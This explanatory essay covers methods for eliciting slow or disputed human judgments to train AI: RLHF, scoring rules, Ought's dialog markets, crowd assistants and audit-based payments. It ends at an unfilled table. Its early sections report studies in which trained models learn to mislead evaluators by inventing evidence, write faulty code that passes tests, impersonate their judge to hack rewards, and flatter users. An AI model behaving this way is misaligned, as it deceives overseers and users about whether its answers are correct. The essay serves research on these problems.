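# Using structured dialogue and market mechanisms to elicit judgments for AI training

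## Training on judgments that are slow, costly or disputed

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments. In the simplest arrangement, a person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. The labels, rankings or rewards that a model learns from are called the training signal. A good signal is easy to get when a person can recognise the better answer at a glance or a program can check it. For many questions, neither is possible. Checking whether a politician's claim about jobs is accurate may take hours of research, and experts may go on disagreeing about how a chatbot should answer someone in distress, however long they study the question.

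A deliberative judgment is the answer a person or group gives after taking time to research and discuss a question. Since the 2010s, researchers have proposed and sometimes tested ways of organising people and models to produce such judgments. Some methods pay a crowd to work on one question (dialog markets), some let participants bet on the answer, and some score each answer by comparing it with other people's. Most borrow from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which self-interested people do what the designer wants.

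### How ratings become rewards

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons, in which people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings and can score any answer. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers.

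Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The calculation does not take into account whether either answer is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

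The comparisons are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, for weekly batches over about six weeks. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace raters with an automatic check and reward the answers that pass. Elsewhere they increasingly use AI judges instead of human ones, which costs less but leaves it uncertain whether the judgments are right.

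Another saving comes from distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower, more expensive process. Usually a small model is trained on a large model's outputs. The slow process could also be a panel of people who spend a week on each question, which is why distillation recurs in proposals for training on deliberative judgments.

### Raters without enough time or knowledge

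Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguished an answer's correctness from its approval by a person with limited time and from its training reward score, which are often conflated in practice. Training raises the score, and developers hope that correctness rises too. The team trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the passages and by 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. On passage questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of answers before training and 65% after it under one reward model, and 47% and 70% under another. The trained models learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence,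 and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

More time would have helped those evaluators, but it helps less when the rater doesn't know enough. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give an example with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. A weaker judge brought on the decline sooner. Training the same model to criticise its own answers in front of the judge raised peak accuracy by about two points and largely prevented the decline, provided the critiques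 had a length cap.

Kenton and colleagues could see the peak only because mathematics has known answers, which they used for measurement but not for training. On a task without known answers, a developer would see the reward rise but could not tell when to stop training.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a relatively small model judge its own answers to grade-school arithmetic problems and trained it on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was far smaller when the model could work through the problems. This fits a bound Zhou derives, under which the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, so the gap must be small when most answers are right. Adding judges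 from other model families did not close the gap, because they tended to accept the same errors. Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review closed it, cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%.

Judges can accept obvious errors. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the strongest judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang trained models against judges in twelve pairings. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of them, although acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it.

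Researchers disagree about what makes a judge easy to exploit. Kenton and colleagues see the danger in a judge that is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang found that how deeply a judge was exploited tracked its own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that in two planned comparisons the judge with the larger advantage over its model was exploited sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, which matters because a developer needs to know whether it is enough to keep the judge ahead of the model or whether the judge must be good in absolute terms. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports that AI judges did worse than random guessing against deliberately deceptive models five to twenty times their size.

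Raters also favour qualities that have little to do with truth. A 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), found that human evaluators tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the evidence is mostly observational, so how much of this flattery comes from the ratings is less certain. Reward models can add further distortions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length and vagueness predicted trained models' preferences (an average correlation of +0.36) much better than they predicted people's (−0.12).

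### Raters who disagree

RLHF pools judgments from many raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists among the method's built-in assumptions that pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. This assumption is reasonable when the disagreement comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls such disagreement noise. It treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal that researchers should record and analyse.

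If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether every rater found the choice close or two camps each felt strongly. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards A in both cases, and the second camp's view is not reflected in the result. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the general point that the method of pooling judgments determines which interpretations remain available to the model.

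Experts do not necessarily agree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI replies in mental-health conversations. For the "boundaries" factor, the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects the replies themselves, was 0.087. A label on that factor therefore reflects who gave it more than it reflects the reply. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want reliable labels. Averaging their ratings produced a result that matched no expert's actual judgment.

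### Three kinds of hard question

Some questions have answers that can be checked, but checking them takes time and effort. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), one of the first studies on the subject, used political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. It also gives an example of how long labeling can take. If finding the errors in a lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, a million such labels would take five million hours. A developer can therefore check only a few cases, and the problem is how to learn as much as possible from those few.

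The PolitiFact ratings served as ground truth, meaning an answer that someone can check independently of the people or models under evaluation. The term is relative, since these answers also came from human judgment. Evans and colleagues remark that a PolitiFact rating is itself an especially slow expert judgment, and the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from panels of three to five people working without a time limit.

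Other questions have answers that nobody will ever be able to check. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) examines peer review of scientific papers, in which reviewers score manuscripts. Even if all reviewers share the journal's standards, no later event reveals the score a manuscript deserved, and paying for more reviews doesn't reveal it either.

Informed people also disagree about questions of value, and may continue to. One such question is whether a chatbot talking with a suicidal person should keep a professional distance or offer warmth. The answer depends partly on the consequences, where research could narrow the disagreement, and partly on what care requires. The question may have no single correct label. However many raters the developer samples, it still has to decide whose judgments count and how to treat minority views.

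### Paying for honest probabilities

Suppose a sponsor wants a forecaster's probability that a claim is true, and will later learn whether it is. The obvious payment, equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting it honestly, and 0.70 from claiming to be certain the claim is true.

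A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring probability forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has this property. For a forecaster who believes p and reports q, the expected score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

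At p = 0.7, the honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × (−0.357) + 0.3 × (−1.204) = −0.611. A report of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.7 × (−0.105) + 0.3 × (−2.303) = −0.765. Exaggerating raises the score a little if the claim is true but lowers it much more if the claim is false. The derivative with respect to the reported probability q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero at q = p. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows that the curve is strictly concave, so no other report does as well.

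Multiplying a proper score by a positive number and adding a constant leaves it proper, so a sponsor could turn negative scores into payments by offering $10 plus $5 times the score. The honest forecaster then expects $6.95 and the exaggerator $6.18. The rule also rewards research. Someone who knows nothing and reports 0.5 scores −0.693. If an hour's reading would leave them 90% confident one way or the other, their expected score would rise to −0.325, and the reading is worthwhile if the increase in expected payment is worth more to them than the hour.

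A drawback is that the penalty is unlimited. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that an expert who assigns probability zero to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. This deters careless certainty, but a sponsor who uses the rule for real payments must limit the permitted reports or choose a bounded rule such as the quadratic score. Market scoring rules, which pay successive traders for improving a shared forecast, build on the same mathematics.

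Payments that look sensible can reward evaluators for overstating their confidence. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, $4 and $2 at 75% confidence, and $2 for "unsure". An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The team knew the scheme was improper. They had meant to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warned against reading the stated confidences as probabilities.

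When one forecaster is paid for predicting an outcome that will become known, honest reporting is the best strategy whatever anyone else does, provided the forecaster cares only about the expected payment and cannot influence the outcome. Many of the mechanisms for harder questions are games, in which one participant's pay depends on what others report. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best strategy under stated assumptions, which often include everyone else being honest. Qiu and colleagues prove such a result for payments that need no answer key. If all participants start from the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more. They call the shared starting beliefs unrealistic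 and prove an approximate version for large and varied groups. Both versions assume idealised participants, so only a trial can show how people or trained models respond to the payments.

### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

The first thing to establish about a mechanism is who contributes: paid crowds, experts, ordinary citizens, models or some mixture. The second is what they are paid for, since paying for a verdict, for an argument that changes someone's mind or for a useful piece of evidence will attract different work and different cheating. The third is settlement, the step that fixes the answer used to calculate payments. A proper scoring rule takes that answer as given. Where nobody can check the answer, the mechanism needs a substitute, such as a random audit, other participants' reports or a later opinion, and participants then have a reason to influence it. The last thing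 to establish is how the result is used to train a model, whether as labels to imitate, as comparisons for a reward model or directly as a reward.

In ordinary RLHF, developers pay hired raters for batches of comparisons, and the raters' pay does not depend on whether their judgments match an outside answer. Developers then train a reward model on the comparisons and use it to train the AI model.

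## Dialog markets: paying a crowd to work on one question

A dialog market would pay people to help work out an answer, rather than to choose between finished answers as in RLHF. Andreas Stuhlmüller proposed the idea in 2017 at Ought, a non-profit research organisation that looked for ways to help people think with machine learning. He wanted a system that could deal with vague questions, from "How can I find a better job?" to what to do about the risk of nuclear war. Ought's *Dialog Markets* assumed that machine learning would have a limited capacity for deep reasoning for many years, so people would have to do much of the work.

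### From question to payment

A user types a question into a chat app and can pledge a reward to attract more work on it. The user sees an ordinary conversation. Paid helpers, learned models and simple rule-based bots can all edit the workspace behind it, a shared outline of notes that records what the user has said, the considerations so far and what contributors still need to find out.

*Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (Stuhlmüller, 2017) described the automated part as a loop in which a model reads the workspace and chooses one "cognitive action". It can add, edit, move or delete a note, or choose WAIT, which pauses it until someone else changes the workspace. A note that begins with "@alice" goes to Alice as a message, and her reply appears beneath it. She sees none of the other notes. An ordinary chatbot replies whenever the user writes, but this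 model can act at any time, so it has to choose at every step whether to act.

The market then divides the pledged reward among the edits according to how much each one helped. Evaluating every small edit could cost more than the edits are worth, so Ought planned to evaluate a few in depth and have a model predict the value of the rest.

Suppose Maria, who works in an insurance office, asks whether she should retrain as a nurse and pledges $20. The work might go like this (the case and the amounts are invented):

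| Step | Contributor | Action on the workspace | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-based bot | Adds the headings "About Maria", "Considerations" and "To find out" | $0.50 |
| 2 | Careers adviser | Writes "@maria What do you want to get away from in your present job?" | $3.00 |
| 3 | Learned model | Reads her reply, which mentions a mortgage, and adds "Can she afford two years of study?" | $1.50 |
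| 4 | Careers adviser | Writes "@maria How much have you saved, and what do you spend a month?" | $2.00 |
| 5 | Calculator bot | Adds "$30,000 at $2,000 a month lasts 15 months, 9 months too few" | $1.00 |
| 6 | Former nurse | Notes that two local hospitals pay trainees, and that weekend care work would show Maria whether she likes the job | $9.00 |
| 7 | Learned model | Chooses WAIT | none |
| 8 | Careers adviser | Sends Maria a message that recommends trying weekend care work and then applying to the two hospitals | $3.00 |

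Exact payments are hard to justify. The calculator bot's note was useful only because the adviser had asked for the figures, and the last message mostly passed on what the former nurse knew. One could ask Maria how much worse off she would have been without each edit, but the answers would add up to more than the value of the advice, because the advice needed both the nurse's knowledge and the message that delivered it. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* proposes asking the payer several such questions and inferring a payment from all the answers together. It also warns that some edits make sense only in context. For example, a deletion that makes room for a better outline looks like vandalism to an evaluator who sees only the deletion.

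Settlement is also a weak point. Maria may not know for years whether nursing suited her, so the market pays for advice that seems helpful to her now. Training that rewards approval can make wrong answers more convincing, as it did for evaluators with little time in an experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### What a model could learn from the edits

Developers of conversational systems usually trained them on pairs of a transcript so far and its next sentence. Maria's transcript contains three such pairs, one for each message she received. The third is very hard to learn from because the model would have to get from her savings to paid training places at two hospitals, with no record of the calculation or the nurse's contribution. Stuhlmüller called this "remote supervision" because so much thinking can happen between messages.

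The workspace supplies a different kind of pair, made up of the notes at some moment and the action someone took next. The same conversation yields eight such pairs, each covering a smaller step. A model that could not have produced the final advice might still learn that a mortgage raises the question of money. It can also leave the steps it cannot manage to someone else, which is difficult when it can only output a complete reply.

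One drawback was that nobody had a collection of annotated workspaces, whereas large collections of dialogues already existed. Another was that Stuhlmüller expected the new learning problem to be only somewhat easier than the old one. He proposed the market to address the shortage of data, since every paid edit would become a training example. But the edits record only what contributors write down. If the adviser works everything out in her head and adds a tidy note afterwards, the model learns from the note, not from the reasoning.

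A model trained to imitate people's edits also learns to make their useless ones. Payments help show which edits were worth making. Ought planned to use the money a bot earned as its reward in reinforcement learning. The bot would learn to make edits that pay, and might eventually do better than the people it had first imitated. The payments would also attract programmers to write bots that made useful contributions.

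A bot can also use expected reward to decide when to abstain. Suppose a helpful note earns $1 and an unhelpful one costs its author $0.50. A bot that thinks its note has probability p of being helpful expects to earn p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5 dollars, which is positive only if p is above one third. The model may have waited at step 7 because its draft reply had only a 20% chance of being helpful, so posting it would have lost 20 cents on average. This rule works only if bad edits lose money, because a bot whose worst possible payment was zero would have no reason to hold back.

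It also works only if the bot's probabilities are accurate. Stuhlmüller listed dialogue systems' inability to judge their own replies as one of three obstacles to automation, but largely set it aside. A bot could at least learn from a record of past payments.

The market could also use dialogues to evaluate contributions. To decide what the former nurse's note was worth, it could open a new dialogue with the question "How much should we pay for this contribution?" Contributors to that dialogue might check that the hospitals pay trainees and ask Maria whether she would have thought of care work herself. The record would then help train the model that predicts payments elsewhere. But these contributors also need to be paid, so someone has to value their work too. Spending $30 to evaluate a $9 payment makes sense only if the result improves many other payments.

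### Chorus: a crowd that speaks as one assistant

Several parts of this design already existed in Chorus, a chat assistant run by crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online. Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues presented it in *Chorus* (2013). Workers proposed replies and voted on each other's proposals, and the user received only the replies that a majority of the connected workers supported. A shared memory of important facts helped workers who joined halfway through. The team soon had a separate group of workers maintain the memory, because chatting and keeping notes at the same time was too much.

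Chorus paid workers 3 cents for proposing a reply that the crowd accepted, 1 cent for voting for such a reply and a fiftieth of a cent for any other interaction, because equal pay for every message would have brought in many poor ones. Each further contribution earned less until the user wrote again. Under this scheme, pay can be settled immediately without an evaluator, but it rewards agreement among workers, whereas Ought wanted to pay for helpfulness to the user.

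In a laboratory study with 12 users and 100 workers, the crowd fully addressed 93% of the users' questions. The tasks were scripted and fairly simple, such as planning a trip to Houston or choosing a dog for a small flat. Voting raised the share of on-topic messages from 88% to 96%. Users got the information they wanted in all 24 sessions with a crowd, but not in 4 of the 12 sessions with a single worker. The crowd also replied faster, taking 50 seconds on average compared with 103 seconds for a single worker.

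A public version opened in May 2016. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) covers its first month, in which 59 people held 320 conversations. The first reply took 72 seconds on average. Recruiting and paying the workers cost about $5 per conversation. Later changes cut this to $2.29 but made replies slower.

Some workers exploited the system to collect points or make trouble. A few voted for almost every message, so users received far too many. Nobody voted on entries to the fact board, and one worker filled it with the letter "a" fifty times and the letter "d" thirty times. Another told a user that the system needed to verify his real name. To protect privacy, Ought's plan allowed for confidentiality agreements with contributors, but its shared workspace would have been at least as open to spam as the fact board.

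Voting worked badly when there was no agreed answer. When asked who should be the Democratic candidate for president in 2016, the crowd replied with both Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton. After more than 420 people had used the system in over 2,200 conversations, Huang (2019) concluded in *On Automating Conversations* that worker consensus breaks down in open-ended discussions, and that a list of facts cannot organise the arguments about a question such as which school to attend. Dialog markets were meant for such questions, so the success of Chorus with trips and recipes is weak evidence that they would work. A structured workspace might organise the arguments, but it would not make contributors agree.

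### Evorus: adding bots to the crowd

Chorus also produced training data. *Powering Spoken Language Interactions With the Crowd* (Lasecki, Ritter and Bigham, 2014) pointed out that every user message produced several competing replies with votes, which a model could use to learn to rank replies. The paper also suggested letting automated systems propose replies, treating them like any other unreliable worker.

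Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) built such a system, *Evorus*, on top of Chorus, with chatbots proposing replies alongside the workers. In its later version, Evorus ranked the bots by how often the crowd had accepted their replies and by how closely the new message resembled those they had answered well. It queried the top bot and one other chosen at random, so that new bots had a chance to be tried.

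Another program, the vote bot, learned from past votes to approve workers' replies. The team used the workers' reward points to decide how confident the bot had to be before voting. A correct vote saved the 600 points that a worker would have earned for it. A mistaken vote had a 69% chance of getting a bad reply accepted, in which case the workers who had proposed and supported the reply earned about 1,285 points, so the average cost of a mistake was 889 points. A vote therefore saves points on average if its chance of being right is above 889/(600 + 889), or about 60%. In tests on past conversations, a confidence threshold of 0.65 worked best, but the team chose 0.7 to be cautious. This is close to Ought's rule for abstaining, except that the designers set one threshold for all cases and the bot earned nothing itself.

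Between March and September 2017, 80 people held 281 conversations with Evorus. In the first phase, bots supplied 12% of the replies that users received. Compared with conversations run by people alone, each accepted message needed 14% fewer human votes, and the cost of a message was 14 cents instead of 21. The conversations without bots took place in the following months, so the different period may explain part of the difference. Outside raters gave the two kinds of conversation similar scores, with satisfaction slightly higher with bots (3.57 against 3.47 out of 5) and clarity lower (3.74 against 4.04).

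Paying for accepted replies can give programmers in a dialog market a reason to submit a bot that gives generic replies. The most successful bot in that phase ignored the conversation and chose at random from 13 stock phrases, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" Workers accepted 42% of its proposals, compared with 31% for a bot that looked up replies to similar messages and 72% for human proposals. When the team began to require two human votes for each automated reply, the bot that looked up replies moved into first place.

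### What Ought built instead

Ought never reported a working dialog market. In its July report, Ought (2018) described a new main project, factored cognition, which tests whether people can solve a hard problem in small pieces when no contributor sees the whole. It had built two prototypes, including Mosaic, a web app in which users broke a question into subquestions. It had also tried to predict people's slow judgments from their quick ones, which a dialog market would need to do to set payments. Ought concluded that the data were unsuitable and that the prediction project had taken a lot of work for little scientific gain.

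The closest thing to the shared workspace was Relay, an app that Ought (2018) described in its report that December. Each participant worked on a problem for ten minutes and then left notes for the next. Participants made 281 attempts on 40 mathematical and programming puzzles and solved four. These puzzles have definite answers and many require a single insight, so we can infer little from the result about a question like Maria's. It does show that handing over work is inefficient, as did the experiments with Mosaic, where a group took at least one to two hours to answer reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes.

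The same report suggests why Ought stopped mentioning the market. Ought now wanted methods that would improve with better models or more computing power "without requiring additional data generated by humans", whereas the market had been designed to generate such data. Ought also wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems piecemeal at all, and a few dozen volunteers could help test this without a payment system.

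In 2019 Ought changed direction again, from dividing up the work of answering a question to dividing up the work of judging answers. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and there is no point in rebuilding answers from small pieces if experts or models can already answer well. Judgments are also more useful for training, because a demonstration shows a model what to do but does not score the alternatives.

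In Ought's experiments, a judge who could read no more than 650 characters questioned two experts who had read a whole music review. One expert was honest and the other tried to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a new judge used the same procedure to decide which expert's reply was honest. One case ran for more than two months and used 195 assignments among 22 people without reaching a verdict, and Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. A dialog market that opened a dialogue about each disputed payment would face the same growth in work.

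Language models helped little at the time. A system based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, answered about 30% of a set of multi-step web questions. Ought judged machine learning "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning" and ran its experiments mainly with people.

As models improved, the organisation turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find scientific papers and extract information from them. Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. Elicit reported more than 200,000 users a month that year. It kept the aim of improving people's reasoning, but it helps them with software instead of a paid crowd.

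### Which assumptions have aged

The central assumption in 2017 was that people would do most of the thinking in any such system, which is no longer true. In 2026 a single language model can ask Maria about her savings, do the sum, search for hospitals that pay trainees and write the reply. It can call a calculator or a search engine, as the workspace was meant to allow. Current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can improve that reasoning with reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the result. This removes much of the case for paying people to record each step. The 12% share of replies that bots supplied in Evorus reflects the chatbots of its day and doesn't indicate what a model could do now.

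The difficulties with judging contributions remain more relevant. A bot that judged its own notes as leniently as Zhou's small model judged its own answers would rarely choose WAIT. A bot trained on payments also has an incentive to make its notes look valuable, which carries the same risk Kenton and colleagues observed when their model learned to impersonate the judge.

Ought expected useful edits to be scarce and hoped that payment would attract them. A model can now produce a plausible edit for far less than it costs to evaluate one carefully, so a dialog market built today would have to spend most of its money on evaluation. Paying the former nurse would still make sense if what she knows about the two hospitals is not written down anywhere.

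## Judging a few cases in depth and predicting the rest

Careful evaluation can cost more than the work it evaluates, and not only in dialog markets. Ought gives the example of someone who sets aside $100 to improve a Wikipedia page and finds a month later that volunteers have made about 500 edits, some changing a single character and some undoing others. That leaves an average of 20 cents per edit, which might buy a minute of an evaluator's time. A developer who wants considered judgments on a million model outputs faces much the same problem. Ought's plan for dialog markets, to evaluate a few cases in depth and predict the rest, could help both the funder and the developer.

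### Random audits

Ought starts from a rule in which the payer evaluates each contribution with a small probability ε, and pays r/ε for an evaluated contribution that turns out to be worth r. Unevaluated contributions earn nothing. The expected payment is ε × r/ε = r, so contributors receive the right amount on average even if the payer evaluates very few contributions. This holds only if contributors cannot tell in advance which contributions the payer will evaluate.

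Suppose a contribution is worth $3 and the payer audits 5% of contributions. The contributor gets $60 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. The standard deviation of the payment is

r × √((1 − ε)/ε) = 3 × √19 ≈ $13.08

Someone who makes 200 such contributions expects $600, with a standard deviation of $185. Someone who makes only one will probably get nothing. Most people dislike that much risk and would want higher pay or stay away. Auditing less often saves money but increases the risk. If a careful evaluation costs $30, auditing 5% of contributions adds $1.50 to the cost of each $3 contribution. Auditing 1% would reduce this to 30 cents but raise the standard deviation to about $30 per contribution.

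Ought did not expect anyone to use the rule in this form. It was useful because it showed that correct incentives are possible with little evaluation. The remaining problem is to reduce the variance of the payments while adding as little bias as possible. Stuhlmüller thought he first came across this view in a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

### Reducing the variance with predictions

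Suppose a model can predict a contribution's value from cheap information. The payer can pay the prediction m every time and add a scaled correction after an audit:

payment = m + (A/ε) × (r − m)

Here A is 1 if the payer audits the contribution and 0 otherwise. Since A equals 1 with probability ε, the expected correction is r − m and the expected payment is r, however wrong the prediction is. The standard deviation is now |r − m| × √((1 − ε)/ε), so it depends on the size of the prediction error and not on the value of the contribution. If the model predicts $2.50 for the $3 contribution, the contributor always gets $2.50, plus another $10 after an audit. The mean is still $3, and the standard deviation falls from $13.08 to $2.18.

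Ought proposed a slightly different rule, which pays the exact value of audited contributions and the predicted value of all others. This makes payments very steady, but they still contain most of the prediction error. The table compares the rules at an audit rate of 5%. Its last column shows the average payment for a worthless contribution that the model also values at $2.50.

| Rule | Payment after an audit | Payment without an audit | Average | Standard deviation | Average for a worthless contribution |
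|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled payment or nothing | $60.00 | $0 | $3.00 | $13.08 | $0 |
| Exact value or prediction | $3.00 | $2.50 | $2.53 | $0.11 | $2.38 |
| Prediction plus scaled correction | $12.50 | $2.50 | $3.00 | $2.18 | $0 |

Better predictions also reduce the number of audits needed. When audits are rare, halving the prediction error lets the payer audit about a quarter as often with the same variance. But if the model had predicted $7 for the $3 contribution, the standard deviation would have been $17.44, which is worse than with no prediction at all.

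Statisticians use the same correction to estimate averages. In simulation it is known as a control variate, and *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies it to comparisons between language models. A related method, prediction-powered inference, combines a few human labels with many model labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

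λ × (average prediction on unlabelled cases) + average of (human label − λ × prediction) on labelled cases

The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. At λ = 0 it uses only the human labels, and with a suitable λ the predictions never increase the variance. Suppose a model judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, the judge approves 79% and experts approve 70%. With λ = 1, the estimated approval rate is 80 + (70 − 79) = 71%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the human labels measure the judge's systematic error, and each additional model label reduces the variance without adding bias.

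The method corrects the average but not the individual labels, so a developer who trains on the judge's 10,000 verdicts still trains on its mistakes. The developer could instead use the corrected score as a reward in reinforcement learning. In the basic algorithms, each answer shifts the model in proportion to its reward, so a reward that is right on average also shifts the model in the right direction on average. But the corrected rewards are noisy. If the judge gives a worthless answer 0.9 and the developer audits 1% of answers, an audit changes that answer's reward to 0.9 − 0.9/0.01 = −89.1, which would overwhelm the other rewards in the batch.

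### Contributors who learn to please the predictor

Ought expected a contributor's identity, their past rewards and other people's votes to predict the value of a contribution better than its content would, at least with the machine learning of 2017. But people will try to manipulate any such feature once money depends on it. If long comments on a discussion site tend to be good and the site starts to reward length, people will write long, bad comments, and length will stop predicting quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. Ought acknowledged that this would make the learning problem harder but expected to find techniques to handle it.

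How much a contributor can gain by exploiting the predictor's errors depends on the payment rule. Suppose someone discovers that notes with an impressive list of references get a prediction of $2.50, and starts producing worthless notes with such lists. Under Ought's rule they earn $2.38 a note on average, because 95% of the notes are not audited. Under the scaled correction they earn nothing on average, but only because they owe $47.50 on the one note in twenty that is audited. If the payer cannot collect that money, so that the lowest possible payment is zero, the average goes back up to $2.38.

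A deposit would solve this in principle. Wei Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, considered a similar problem, in which an online forum's trusted moderators cannot read every comment. Christiano had proposed training a model to predict the moderators' decisions, mainly from readers' votes. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed letting people bet on the decisions. Dai suggested using the model to set the opening odds and letting people bet against it where they saw mistakes. Each commenter would also have to bet that a moderator would approve the comment, which amounts to a refundable deposit. One reader objected that a forum with deposits would get very few comments. In the example above, the contributor would have to put down $47.50 to earn $3. Auditing 20% of contributions would reduce the largest possible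 loss to $10 but quadruple the cost of evaluation.

Without deposits, an attacker could corrupt the predictor. They might create fake accounts that vote in a fixed pattern on comments the moderators are sure to hide, until the predictor learns to associate the pattern with hiding. The accounts could then vote in the same pattern on any comment the attacker wants hidden.

In reply to Dai, Christiano suggested that moderators review the comments on which bettors persistently disagree, once the money at stake covers the cost of the review. This focuses the moderators' time on hard cases, but disputed comments are not a representative sample, so reviewing them does not reveal how often the predictor is wrong overall. A comment that every bettor misjudges in the same way is also never reviewed. A payer who audits some cases more often than others can still avoid bias by dividing each correction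 by the probability that the case was audited, as long as every case has some chance of being audited.

### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Both payment rules that use predictions assume that an expensive judgment can be predicted from something that costs less to collect. Evans and colleagues tested quick judgments of the same question as the predictor. Someone who has watched 30 seconds of a lecture cannot have checked its facts, but their impression is still some evidence of what they would conclude after checking. If quick judgments cost much less, a developer might learn more from many quick judgments and a few slow ones than from spending the whole budget on slow ones.

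The team collected about 26,500 probability judgments on two tasks. The first used 2,379 Fermi questions, which people answer by rough estimation. Participants judged whether a quantity was below a given number, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and could not look anything up. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 for a final answer. In the second task, they judged whether each of 1,769 statements by politicians was true, in periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and could use a search engine.

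In a pilot with crowd workers, the team could not find a payment scheme that got people to make an effort without looking up the answers to the Fermi questions. Workers could also avoid the effort by answering 50% every time. The main study therefore used volunteers who wanted to improve their judgment.

The algorithms had to predict a given person's final probability on a given question. Several used collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations, which predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who have responded similarly. One version looked for the nearest matches, another (singular value decomposition, or SVD) summarised each person and question by a few numbers, and others learned such summaries with a neural network. A hierarchical Bayesian regression used only the answers people had given to the same question and how these changed over time, without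 considering who was answering or the question's text.

The team hid most of the slow judgments from the algorithms during training to simulate a budget spent mostly on quick ones. The heaviest masking left slow judgments for only 3% of person-question pairs. The scores below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Statements, all slow judgments kept | Statements, 3% kept | Fermi, all kept | Fermi, 3% kept |
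|---|---|---|---|---|
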